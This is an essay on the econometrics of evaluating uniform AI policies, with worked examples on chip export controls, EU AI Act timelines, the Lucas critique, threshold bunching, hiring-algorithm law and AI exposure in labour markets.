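On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales that quarter before the requirement, and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship. The total of $7.1 billion is well above the company's average quarterly sales of all products in China the year before, which were about $4.3 billion. Growing demand for AI may explain part of the increase, but the customers' haste suggests that stockpiling explains much of it.

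Stockpiling makes a before-and-after comparison exaggerate the effect of a restriction. Suppose firms would buy 100,000 chips a quarter without controls, and a rule cuts that to 70,000. In the quarter before the rule starts, firms also buy 20,000 chips that they would otherwise have bought in the next quarter. Sales are then 120,000 before the rule and 50,000 after it, an apparent fall of 70,000. But over the two quarters firms bought 170,000 chips instead of 200,000, so the rule reduced purchases by only 30,000. The comparison overstates the reduction by 40,000, twice the stockpile, because the 20,000 chips raise the first quarter's sales and lower the second's.

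Customers' fear of a rule can also inflate a company's own estimate of its losses from that rule. Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next quarter compared with what it could have sold without the licence rule, according to Fortune's *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant* (2025). If customers had never feared a rule, they would probably have ordered fewer chips, and Nvidia would have had less to lose.

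Buyers of chip-making equipment also acted early. A source told the South China Morning Post in early 2023 that fear of further controls partly explained unusually large orders. Japan had not yet formally begun to make its rule. China's equipment imports rose from $2.4 billion in October 2022 to $4.3 billion in October 2023, according to customs data reported by Cao. In the first seven months of 2024 they rose 44% to $25.9 billion, according to Mobile World Live's *China chipmaking equipment imports soar*, while the industry's worldwide capital spending fell in the first half of the year. But China was also subsidising new chip factories, which would have needed equipment anyway.

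Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, tried to separate the effect of US controls from such trends. They compared exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries and exports of uncontrolled chip-related products to China. After the US controls, equipment exports to China from other major suppliers rose by 66% on average. Exports rose by 139% from the EU and by 65% from Japan. The increase was small at first and became much larger after about eight months, so a shorter study would have missed most of it.

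Bonnet and colleagues suggest that Chinese firms were replacing American equipment, avoiding US rules that extend to foreign suppliers, and buying before Europe and Japan imposed controls. They could not measure how much each reason contributed. They found no statistically significant unusual changes before the US controls began in October 2022, but this check could not detect stockpiling ahead of the later Dutch and Japanese controls, because that stockpiling would have happened after October 2022. Their estimate of the effect of US policy therefore probably includes reactions to rules that other governments had not yet made.

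Early compliance, by contrast, makes a before-and-after comparison understate a rule's effect. If a safety rule reduces incidents from 200 to 160 a quarter, but careful firms comply early and bring the number down to 170 before the start date, the comparison shows a fall of 10 instead of 40. Researchers can use a baseline from before firms reacted, but this leaves more time for unrelated changes. They also have to know when firms started to react, which can be before any official announcement, as it was with the chip buyers. The economist Robert Lucas argued that expectations can change how people respond to a policy as well as when they respond.

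### Choosing a start date for the AI Act

The AI Act has several possible start dates, and the EU has moved some of them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. The timetable below follows Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

| Date | What starts | Original date |
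|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Same |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices; duties on staff AI literacy | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for new systems, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot; the EU AI Office's enforcement powers | Same |
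| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | New |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 |

The choice of start date determines the counterfactual. A researcher might compare 2028 with the years before the Commission's 2021 proposal to try to measure the effect of the whole law, including the preparations it prompted. Comparing the months on either side of 2 December 2027 measures only what changes when the high-risk duties become binding on firms that have known about them for years. This second effect could be close to zero even if the first is large.

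A wrong date usually makes a lasting effect look smaller. Suppose a researcher compares the average outcome in the n quarters before a chosen date with the average in the n quarters after it, and the rule changes the outcome by a constant amount b. If the effect begins k quarters after the chosen date, only n − k of the later quarters include it, and the estimate is b(1 − k/n). If it begins k quarters before the date, k of the earlier quarters also include it, and the estimate is the same. With eight quarters on each side, an error of a year in either direction halves the estimated effect.

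In 2025 a researcher might reasonably have planned to use 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties. Those duties did not start that day, so data from around that date can't show the effect of their taking force. The data also can't cleanly show what happens without a rule, because the transparency duties and the AI Office's enforcement powers did start then.

Even on the new dates, the duties will not cover every high-risk system at once. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 will come under the requirements only if their providers substantially modify them afterwards. The European Union applies this exemption to each type and model. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling further units under the old conditions as long as the design stays the same. (High-risk systems intended for public authorities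 must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

Providers therefore have a reason to launch systems shortly before the deadline and avoid major changes afterwards. If many launched in late 2027 and few in 2028, comparing the two years would make it look as if innovation had collapsed. The exemption would also delay any safety benefit. If a quarter of the systems in use were covered after one year, and the duties halved incidents at those systems, total incidents would fall by only 12.5%, assuming all systems had been equally risky. Researchers could compare exempt systems with covered ones, but the exempt systems would be older, and providers would have chosen which ones to launch early.

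### Why the staged dates don't create a control group

The AI Act's duties start at different times, but each duty, including those for hiring, starts on the same date in every member state. Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* states that the regulation is "directly applicable in all Member States".

Suppose a duty changes the number of incidents per million people by b in both Germany and Portugal. Other causes change it by g in Germany and p in Portugal. The total changes are b + g and b + p. Subtracting one from the other gives

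(b + g) − (b + p) = g − p

The effect of the duty cancels out, leaving only the difference between the other causes. If the duty's effects differed between the two countries, the result would also include that difference, but it still wouldn't show the size of either effect.

The timetable allows comparisons between kinds of AI system. For eight months from December 2027, the high-risk duties will cover new hiring software but not new AI medical devices. But the two have different customers, accidents and rates of technical progress, so medical devices are a poor guide to what would have happened to hiring software without the duties. Differences in enforcement could also allow comparisons between countries, since some governments were late in setting up the authorities that supervise the Act. But those countries may also differ in how much AI their firms use or how well they record incidents.

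### Firms that complied before the postponement

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states' governments reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, when some IT teams were already working towards the August deadline, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*. The postponement took effect on 27 July, only six days before the high-risk duties would have applied. By then, some firms had presumably finished preparing and others had barely started.

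The prepared firms' next steps could show how much of their effort depended on the deadline. If many of them stop testing systems for bias or cut the staff who monitor them, the legal duty probably kept those measures in place. If they continue, the reason is less clear, because they may find the measures useful, have already paid most of the cost, or expect to need them in December 2027. Researchers would have to know what each firm was doing before the delay became likely, since firms that expected it may have slowed their preparations as early as November 2025.

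The delay also leaves prepared and unprepared firms under the same law for sixteen months. Suppose prepared firms have 4 serious incidents per 100 systems during this time, and unprepared firms have 9. Preparation may have prevented some incidents, but well-run firms are probably both safer and more likely to prepare early. If the rates were 5 and 9 before anyone prepared, 4 points of the gap already existed, and preparation might account for the other 1. Researchers could therefore learn more from firms' early preparations if regulators had incident records from before 2025.

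The EU attributed the postponement to delays with technical standards and national authorities, and to a compliance burden "heavier than expected". A fall in compliance spending after May 2026 could reflect the missing standards as well as the new deadline, because firms can't efficiently meet requirements that are still unfinished. Firms that have seen one deadline move may also expect the next to move. If they wait longer to prepare for December 2027 than they did for August 2026, the size of their early reaction to the first deadline won't reliably predict the size of their reaction to the second.

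## How firms change their behaviour when the rule changes

A correct estimate of one AI policy's effects may still be a poor predictor of the next policy's effects. A company deciding whether to retrain staff, buy servers or sign a long contract with an AI provider has to guess what the law will be in two or three years. If a new policy changes that guess, the company may respond differently to the same tax bill. This problem is known as the Lucas critique. Relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change how they make decisions when the policy changes.

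### Reactions that depend on the policy

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), started from the way economists then used large statistical models to advise governments. They described the economy with an equation of the form

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t)

Here y_t is the state of the economy in period t, such as employment and prices, x_t is policy, such as a tax rate, and ε_t stands for random shocks. The numbers in θ measure how strongly people and firms react. Economists estimated θ from past data, put different future tax rates into x, and compared the results. This works only if θ stays the same whichever policy the government chooses.

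Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decisions, and that those decisions depend on what people expect. He therefore described policy as a rule, x_t = G(y_t, λ, η_t), where λ contains the rule's settings (for example, how much a tax rises when unemployment rises) and η_t is a random departure from the rule. The economy then follows

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ(λ), ε_t)

A change in λ changes both the taxes firms pay and how they respond to any given tax. Data from the old regime reveal θ only for the old λ.

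Lucas was mainly concerned with inflation. Statistical models of the time implied that a government could permanently raise output by keeping inflation higher. In Lucas's model, sellers produce more when prices rise unexpectedly, because they mistake part of the general rise for a better price for their own goods. If inflation usually runs at 2%, a year of 5% brings extra output. If the government keeps inflation at 5%, sellers come to expect it and the extra output disappears, although a regression on the old data would have predicted that it would last.

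Lucas accepted that the models forecast well a few quarters ahead. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations when errors appeared, which works as long as θ drifts slowly. But good short-term forecasts were no evidence that a model could predict the effects of a new policy. Similarly, an analyst who predicts next quarter's AI spending accurately may be badly wrong about how a token tax would change it.

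### A tax credit that companies expect to end

Lucas's most concrete example is the investment tax credit, which lets a company deduct part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. When the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effects of such tax changes, they assumed that companies thought each one was permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight a recession wants companies to think it is temporary, so that they invest now instead of later.

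The size of the error depends on what it costs to use a machine for a year, which is its price plus a year's interest, minus its value at the end of the year. Lucas assumed a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year. With no credit, a $100 machine costs $114 − $85 = $29 to use for a year. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price to $90, but it also lowers the used machine's value, because next year's buyers can get new ones for $90 too. The cost is then $102.60 − $76.50 = $26.10. If the credit lasts only this year, next year's buyers will pay $100 for a new machine, so the used one is still worth $85 and the cost is $102.60 − $85 = $17.60.

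Expectations also matter in years without a credit. A company that expects a credit next year will avoid buying a machine at full price today.

| What companies expect | Cost with the credit off | Cost with the credit on | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance of a credit, but permanent once granted | $29.0 | $26.1 | $2.9 |
| A 20% chance of a credit each year, lasting one year | $30.7 | $17.6 | $13.1 |
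| A credit every other year | $37.5 | $17.6 | $19.9 |

In Lucas's model, the amount of equipment companies want changes in proportion to the change in this cost. Switching on the credit therefore has about 7 times as much effect in the last row as in the first, and about 4.5 times as much in the middle row, which Lucas considered more realistic. He assumed companies adjust fully within a year, and thought slower adjustment would probably make the ratio somewhat smaller.

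Lucas did not think this arithmetic could give the actual effect of the credit that the United States introduced in 1962. A researcher would have to know what rule companies thought the government was following, and this might be impossible to work out because the policy was so new. A researcher studying the first AI tax would have the same problem.

### A temporary AI levy and a lasting one

With Lucas's figures, a 10% levy on AI servers that everyone expects to last raises the annual cost of using a $100 server from $29 to $31.90. If the levy is unexpected and everyone knows it will end after a year, the cost rises to $40.40, because a company can avoid the levy by waiting. The temporary levy therefore adds about four times as much to the cost, and server purchases would fall about four times as far. If servers lost 40% of their value each year instead of 15%, the temporary levy would add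 about twice as much as the lasting one.

Hiring would probably respond in the opposite way. Imagine a call centre that pays an extra $50,000 a year because of a token tax. It could avoid the tax by handing the work back to people, at the same running cost as the AI before tax, but recruiting and training them would cost $120,000. If the manager expects the tax to end after one year, hiring saves $50,000 and costs $120,000, so the centre keeps using AI. If she expects it to last four years, hiring saves $200,000 and is worthwhile. An economist who studied the one-year tax would conclude that token taxes create no jobs, and would be wrong about the lasting one. The same economist, studying servers, would expect a lasting levy to reduce purchases far more than it would. (A temporary pilot of an AI rule raises the same difficulty.)

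Companies may not expect a tax to last as long as the statute specifies. Congress could pass a permanent token tax that most companies expect the next Congress to repeal. A change in the opinion polls could then alter their hiring even though the tax rate stayed the same. Researchers could ask companies each year how long they expect the tax to last, and check whether those that expect it to last longer respond differently.

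Casar's bill would at least make its rule public in advance, since it ties the tax rates to unemployment. Lucas thought economists could assess a tax rule well if it was stable and everyone understood it, and he concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond must tell them what the policy is. But economists would still have to learn how θ changes with λ, which requires data from several rules, and a single token tax provides only one value of λ.

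### How much do the reactions shift in practice?

Few economists dispute Lucas's logic, but they disagree about how much it matters in practice. In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) noted that studies had found clear changes in how the Federal Reserve set interest rates after about 1980, yet simple statistical models of the US economy, which ignore expectations, often appeared stable across the same period.

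Rudebusch simulated economies in which people look ahead and know the central bank's rule. The bank followed one rule for 120 quarters and another for the next 120. He based the rule changes on estimates for the Fed. He fitted a simple model without expectations to each simulated history and tested whether its coefficients had changed between the two halves. The test should detect a change in about 5% of histories by chance alone. In his main simulations, it detected one in 6% of histories in the median case and in 15.8% at most. The coefficients had changed, but by too little to matter much economically. When he roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to 45%.

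A test can also miss a change that matters. *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (Lindé, 2001) used a different simulated economy, in which the critique was quantitatively important, and found that a standard test could not detect it in small samples. Rudebusch replied that Lindé's model reproduced the movements of the real economy poorly. *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006) pointed out that the usual tests assume random errors are equally large before and after the policy change, although a change in monetary policy can make the whole economy more or less volatile. After allowing for this, the paper found that the critique mattered in both simulated and actual US data. By contrast, the meta-analysis *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000) found that the empirical support for the critique disappeared once it discounted studies with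 questionable specifications.

Rudebusch measured how large the shifts were as well as whether a test detected them, so his results are reassuring about modest changes to a familiar policy. They offer little reassurance about a first tax on AI. He warned that a model that stayed reliable through past policy changes might not suit policies outside historical experience.

### Building an untried rule from past surprises

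McKay and Wolf (2023) proved in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* that researchers can sometimes use data from one policy rule to predict the effects of another while avoiding Lucas's objection. Their method uses several different policy surprises, including news about future policy.

A two-year example shows how it works. Suppose researchers have studied two surprises under an existing token tax. In one, the government raised the tax by 1 percentage point for this year only, and AI use this year fell by 4%. In the other, it announced that the tax would rise by 1 point next year only, and AI use this year fell by 1%, because some companies cancelled projects that would have taken longer than a year. A proposed new rule would raise the tax by 2 points this year and 3 points next year. The predicted fall in AI use this year is

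2 × 4% + 3 × 1% = 11%

In 1995, Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed an older method that uses only the first kind of surprise and applies a new one each year. It would predict a fall of 8% this year, because the companies in its calculation do not expect next year's increase. McKay and Wolf's method avoids this error by assuming that companies know the whole path of the tax from the start.

The method can also handle a tax that responds to the economy. To predict what would happen if the tax were always φ times unemployment, a researcher solves

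τ + Aν = φ(u + Bν)

Here τ and u are the paths of the tax and of unemployment under the existing rule. ν lists the sizes of the surprises, and A and B contain their estimated effects on the tax and on unemployment. The solution is the combination of surprises that makes the new rule hold this year and in everyone's expectations for later years. Adding the effects of those surprises to τ and u gives the paths under the new rule.

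The proof requires effects to be proportional, so that a 10-point tax has ten times the effect of a 1-point tax. It also requires firms to care only about the current and expected path of the tax, not why the government chose it. This would fail if a sudden AI safety rule led companies to believe that officials knew of a hidden danger. Finally, an exact answer may require a different surprise for every period over which the policy matters. McKay and Wolf had only two surprises when they applied the method to US interest rates, one short-lived and one more gradual. They combined the two to get as close as possible to each alternative rule. This approximated most of the rules they tried quite accurately, but not a fixed interest rate.

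Central banks change interest rates many times a decade, so researchers have some surprise changes to study. AI policy has produced very few, and no country has a history of token-tax changes. McKay and Wolf also say their method suits changes in how a policy responds to booms and slumps better than changes that move the economy to a new long-run position. Introducing an AI tax or requiring safety tests for the first time is likely to be the second kind of change.

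### French firms with 49 employees

Firms' adaptation is easiest to see when a rule applies only above a certain size. Such a threshold also provides something that a fully uniform intervention lacks, a group of exempt firms. In a regression discontinuity design, researchers compare firms just above the threshold with firms just below it. If c is the threshold and Y the outcome,

effect at c = (average Y just above c) − (average Y just below c)

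Researchers usually fit a line to the data on each side of c and measure the gap between the lines at c. They assume that without the rule, Y would have changed smoothly through c. This assumption is plausible if firms can't control which side of c they are on, but not if they stay small to avoid the rule.

In France, for example, a firm with 50 employees has to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, and take on several other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that far fewer manufacturing firms had 50 employees than 49. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% still had 49 the following year, while 4% of firms with 47 still had 47.

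Firms with just under 50 employees were also unusually productive for their size, probably because some of them would have grown if the duties had not existed. A regression discontinuity study of productivity would therefore compare capable firms that had stayed small to avoid the duties with more ordinary firms above the threshold. The duties could then appear to reduce productivity even if they had no effect on it.

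Bunching analysis uses this avoidance to estimate the cost of the rule. Researchers estimate how many firms there would be at each size without the threshold, then infer the cost from the difference between that and the actual number. Garicano and colleagues used the fact that firm sizes usually follow a power law, in which the number of firms falls by the same proportion each time size doubles. In their estimates, there would be about 3.5 times as many firms with 20 employees as with 40. The French data had more firms than this pattern predicted at and just below 49 employees, and fewer between 50 and about 59. Above that, the numbers followed a power law again, but at a lower level than the smaller firms implied. The lower level suggests that the cost rises with every worker, since a one-off cost would matter less to larger firms.

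The main estimate is that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. The model also gives a one-off saving worth 94% of one worker's annual wage, perhaps because the required record-keeping helps firms run better. The net cost of hiring the fiftieth worker is then 50 × 2.3% − 94%, or about 21% of a worker's annual wage.

This estimate depends on how quickly a manager's ability to use extra workers declines as a firm grows. Other rates of decline that economists have used give a tax of between 0.7% and 5.9% from the same data. Bunching measures only what the duties cost firms, not whether workers became safer.

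The duties also affect exempt firms. In the model, they reduce demand for labour at larger firms, which lowers wages and helps small firms to expand. Garicano and colleagues therefore had to model the whole labour market to estimate the national effect, because comparing firms with 49 and 50 employees could not have measured it. They put the welfare cost at 3.4% of GDP when wages can't fall freely, mostly because of higher unemployment, and at 1.3% when they can.

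### Compute thresholds for AI models

AI laws use thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess those risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

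Few models are close to either of these lines, which is the main obstacle to comparing models just above and just below them. Suppose developers release 40 large models in a year, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. On average, only 1.3 of them would fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25. Finding three models there might suggest that developers were stopping short of the EU's line, but three or more would occur by chance about 14% of the time. The French study had more than 41,000 firms in its main sample and an established pattern of firm sizes to compare them with. For AI models, the pattern shifts as training methods and hardware improve.

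Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a model is above or below a compute threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic reported that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. It also reported that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high, so a researcher who relied on such estimates could put exempt models in the regulated group. A model may also fall below 10^26 because better algorithms let its developer reach a given capability with less compute, rather than because the developer wanted to avoid California's law. Anthropic attributed much of the recent growth in capabilities to such algorithms.

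Developers who wanted to avoid a threshold could, for example, train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, or use less computation in training and more when the model answers questions. Either could keep a model below the threshold without making it less dangerous. Bunching below 10^25 would then show that the law had changed how developers build models, but not that it had reduced risk.

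The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP doesn't fully determine which models are covered. A developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Researchers can allow for this with a "fuzzy" discontinuity design, which divides the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the share of models covered. If the rate of serious incidents were 6 percentage points lower just above the threshold and the share of models covered were 60 percentage points higher, the estimated effect of coverage would be a reduction of 10 percentage points. But a developer with models on both sides of the threshold may use the same safety tests for all of them, and then the jump in incidents would be zero even if the law was the reason for the tests.

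### New York's hiring-algorithm law

A legal definition can work like a threshold, and employers may be able to decide which side they are on. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. But the law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer that decides its recruiters give the tool's score no more weight than other information can conclude that the law does not apply.

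For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. They couldn't tell from the websites whether the other employers didn't use such tools, had decided that their tools fell outside the definition, or had broken the law.

The city also had difficulty identifying non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's office (2025) reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

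This makes the law's effect on discrimination hard to study, because researchers don't know which employers changed their behaviour in response. If only the 18 employers with published audits responded, and the law halved bias at those employers, average bias across all 391 would fall by 2.3%, assuming all of them were equally biased before. A study of the whole city would probably miss a change that small. The published audits don't solve this problem, because employers with bad results have the strongest reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. If those employers don't publish their audits, the published ones will show less bias on average than there is across all the tools in use.

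### Asking managers what they would do

Researchers can study a rule before it exists by asking managers how they would respond. *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 1,245 American managers in health care, transport and retail. Each manager was randomly assigned to read about one of four kinds of AI regulation or a similar text that did not mention regulation. The managers then said in how many of their business processes, up to ten, they would adopt AI in the following year.

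The average answer was 3.4 processes. Reading about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would have required large companies to assess and disclose their AI systems, lowered it by 0.55, or about 16%. Texts about a specific industry regulator's plans had no significant effect. The total AI budgets that managers proposed did not change significantly in the full sample, but those who read about the bill moved 3 percentage points of the budget into planning AI strategy, mostly from staff training and bought-in software. All four regulation texts led managers to rate AI safety as more important.

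The texts were assigned at random, so they probably caused these differences. A before-and-after study would give weaker evidence of cause. But reading about regulation may affect managers differently from being regulated. One of the four texts only reminded managers that existing law, such as liability for negligence, already applied to AI. It lowered intended adoption by at least as much as the text about the bill, although the law had not changed. Managers may have been reacting to a reminder of legal risk, and that reaction may fade within days.

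The effect on adoption was also stronger at firms with revenue below $10 million. The bill was aimed at companies with revenue of at least $50 million, and would have covered these smaller firms only if they held personal data on more than a million consumers. So some managers who planned to use less AI were probably responding to a law that would not have applied to them, though with a real law they could have asked a lawyer whether it did.

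Stated intentions are weak evidence for other reasons too. The managers spent an average of about seven minutes answering and lost nothing if their answers were wrong. Most would need colleagues to agree before their company bought or rejected an AI system. They also answered without seeing how their competitors would respond, whereas a real uniform rule would change every competitor's costs at once. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the authors' summary of a later version of the study, acknowledges that the findings concern what managers intend, not what they do.

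A survey would be more useful if researchers followed the same companies afterwards. Before a token tax begins, they could ask each company how much AI it plans to use and how long it expects the tax to last, and later compare the answers with the company's token bills. If companies that expected the tax to end soon reduced their AI use by less than the others, researchers would have some evidence of how expectations shape the response. They could also learn how far managers' plans tend to differ from actual use, and adjust the answers to the next survey for that error.

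## Comparing jobs and firms that the same rule affects more or less

A uniform rule rarely affects everyone to the same degree. A national token tax would cost a software company that runs AI agents all day far more than it would cost a bakery. Even when no firm escapes a rule, researchers can compare firms or occupations that it affects strongly with others that it affects weakly. This is an exposure design, and its usual equation is

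Y_it = a_i + d_t + b(Exposure_i × Post_t) + e_it

Y_it is the outcome for unit i in period t, for instance the number of jobs in an occupation. The term a_i covers everything about the unit that stays the same over time, and d_t covers whatever changes for all units alike, such as a recession that hits every occupation equally. Exposure_i measures how strongly the rule affects the unit. Post_t is 0 before the rule and 1 afterwards, and e_it is everything else. With two groups, one period before the rule and one after it, the estimate is

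b = (change in Y in the high-exposure group − change in Y in the low-exposure group) / (difference in exposure)

If one group has an exposure of 1 and the other has an exposure of 0, the comparison becomes difference-in-differences, the change in a treated group minus the change over the same period in an untreated group.

The two groups can start at different levels, but b measures the effect of exposure only if they would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the rule, so they usually check whether the groups changed by similar amounts before it.

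### National minimum wages

A national minimum wage sets the same pay floor in places where wages differ widely. On 1 April 1990 the US federal minimum rose from $3.35 to $3.80 an hour. *Using Regional Variation in Wages* (Card, 1992) compared states by the share of workers who had been earning less than the new minimum, because the increase affected states with a larger share more. That share varied a lot, partly because 16 states had already set their own minimums above the old federal rate. Card found that the increase raised teenagers' wages, but found no evidence that it reduced their employment.

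Employers might have needed longer to react. *An Evaluation of Recent Evidence on the Employment Effects* re-analysed the same increase, allowed a full year for employers to respond, and found stronger support for Card's conclusion. The question remains unsettled because later research on 1977 to 2007, which also relied on the uneven effects of federal minimum wages, found large job losses.

Germany introduced its first national minimum wage, €8.50 an hour, in January 2015. About 15% of employees had been earning less than that six months earlier, and two early studies predicted up to 900,000 job losses. Dustmann, Lindner and colleagues (2021), in *Reallocation Effects of the Minimum Wage*, measured the exposure of each of Germany's 401 districts as the percentage by which its total pay would have to rise to bring everyone up to the minimum:

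gap = Σ h_i × max(0, 8.50 − w_i) / Σ h_i × w_i

Here w_i is a worker's hourly wage and h_i is the hours they work. A district with two workers who worked equal hours and earned €7.50 and €12.50 an hour would have a gap of 1/20, or 5%. The actual gaps averaged 1.7% and ranged from 0.2% in Wolfsburg, where Volkswagen has its headquarters, to 3.9% in Mansfeld-Südharz, a rural district in the east.

Wages rose faster in the more exposed districts once the law took effect in 2015. Each additional percentage point of gap raised average wages by about 0.7% to 0.8%. Employment did not fall in these districts relative to the less exposed ones.

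Dustmann and colleagues also followed individual workers. Low-paid workers tend to get larger percentage rises than well-paid ones and are more likely to stop working, even without a minimum wage, so the researchers subtracted the changes that each pay group had experienced between 2011 and 2013. After this adjustment, the hourly wages of workers who had earned less than €8.50 grew 5.4% more between 2014 and 2016 than those of workers who had earned over €12.50. The lower-paid group's chance of still having a job was 0.8 percentage points higher. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation for 2012 to 2014, when there was no minimum wage, and found a wage effect of only 0.9%.

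The estimated effect on employment depended on whether a study compared workplaces or districts. An earlier study compared workplaces and found that employment fell slightly at those with many low-paid staff. Dustmann and colleagues show that low-paid workers moved to larger and better-paying employers, which explains part of this fall. A comparison of workplaces counts such a move as a lost job, but a comparison of districts usually does not, because most workers who moved stayed in the same district. The district comparison also includes people who were out of work in 2014, so it would detect a fall in hiring that a study of existing employees would miss.

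Germany introduced its minimum wage while unemployment was falling, from 7.1% in 2011 to 6.1% in 2016. Dustmann warned in a statement published by University College London that the findings might not apply to other countries or periods.

### Two occupations under a token tax

To study a token tax in the same way, a researcher could measure how much each occupation's employers spent on AI for every $100 of pay before the tax. (Spending after the tax would be a poor measure, because the tax itself would change it.) Suppose the figures are $10 for bookkeepers and $2 for care workers, and that employment changes as follows:

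| | AI spending per $100 of pay | Change in jobs, two years before the tax | Change in jobs, two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | $10 | −6% | −3% |
| Care workers | $2 | +2% | +1% |

After the tax, employment of bookkeepers falls by 4 percentage points relative to care workers. Their exposure differs by 8, so b is −4/8 = −0.5. Each additional dollar of AI spending appears to reduce the number of jobs by 0.5%, and the tax seems to have harmed the occupation that uses more AI.

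But bookkeepers had already fallen behind by 8 points in the two years before the tax. If that trend would have continued without the tax, the tax reduced the loss from 8 points to 4, and b is +0.5. Whether the researcher concludes that the tax destroyed jobs or saved them therefore depends on what they assume about the trend.

Dustmann and colleagues also allowed for earlier trends, but this made little difference to their wage results because wages in the more and less exposed German districts had grown at similar rates. Trends are unlikely to be so similar between occupations that use AI heavily and those that don't. The occupations most exposed to the tax are also the most exposed to the next generation of AI models. If better models arrive in the same two years and eliminate bookkeeping jobs, the estimate of b combines their effect with the tax's. Extending the old trend removes the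 models' effect only if, without the tax, AI would have continued to displace bookkeepers at the old pace.

Spending the tax revenue can also distort the comparison. Casar's bill would spend part of it on jobs in elder care, where employers probably use little AI. Suppose this programme raised care employment by 2 points. Without it, care employment would have fallen by 1%, bookkeepers would have lost only 2 points relative to care workers, and b would be +0.75 after allowing for the earlier trend. The programme would therefore make the tax itself look less helpful to bookkeepers than it was.

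Casar's tax would apply only to large AI companies, which might allow a better comparison. Two accounting firms could use the same amount of AI and benefit equally from new models, while one buys from a taxed supplier and the other from a smaller, untaxed one. Comparing them would better isolate the effect of the tax, at least until the first firm changed supplier.

### ChatGPT as a shock to every occupation

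ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the closest thing so far to a test of this design on AI and jobs. Like a uniform rule, the release reached the whole United States at once, but ChatGPT was much more useful in some occupations than in others.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records from ADP, a company that handles pay for other employers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, using ratings made with the AI model GPT-4, and divided them into five groups.

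They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers in the exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer jobs than if their employment had grown as fast as that of their peers (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

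Older workers had no comparable gap. In a sample of firms that the researchers could follow from 2018, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. For workers over 50, the difference was 0.9 points. If demand for accounting, for example, had simply fallen, accountants of all ages should have lost jobs. A general decline in the exposed occupations therefore can't explain the 17-point difference between the two gaps, though something else that particularly harmed young office workers could.

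Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. Earlier versions of their paper emphasised a regression that compared workers within the same firm, but its results were sensitive to how they processed the data. Their headline figure is now a simple comparison of growth rates, which requires fewer modelling choices but accounts for fewer alternative causes.

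### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

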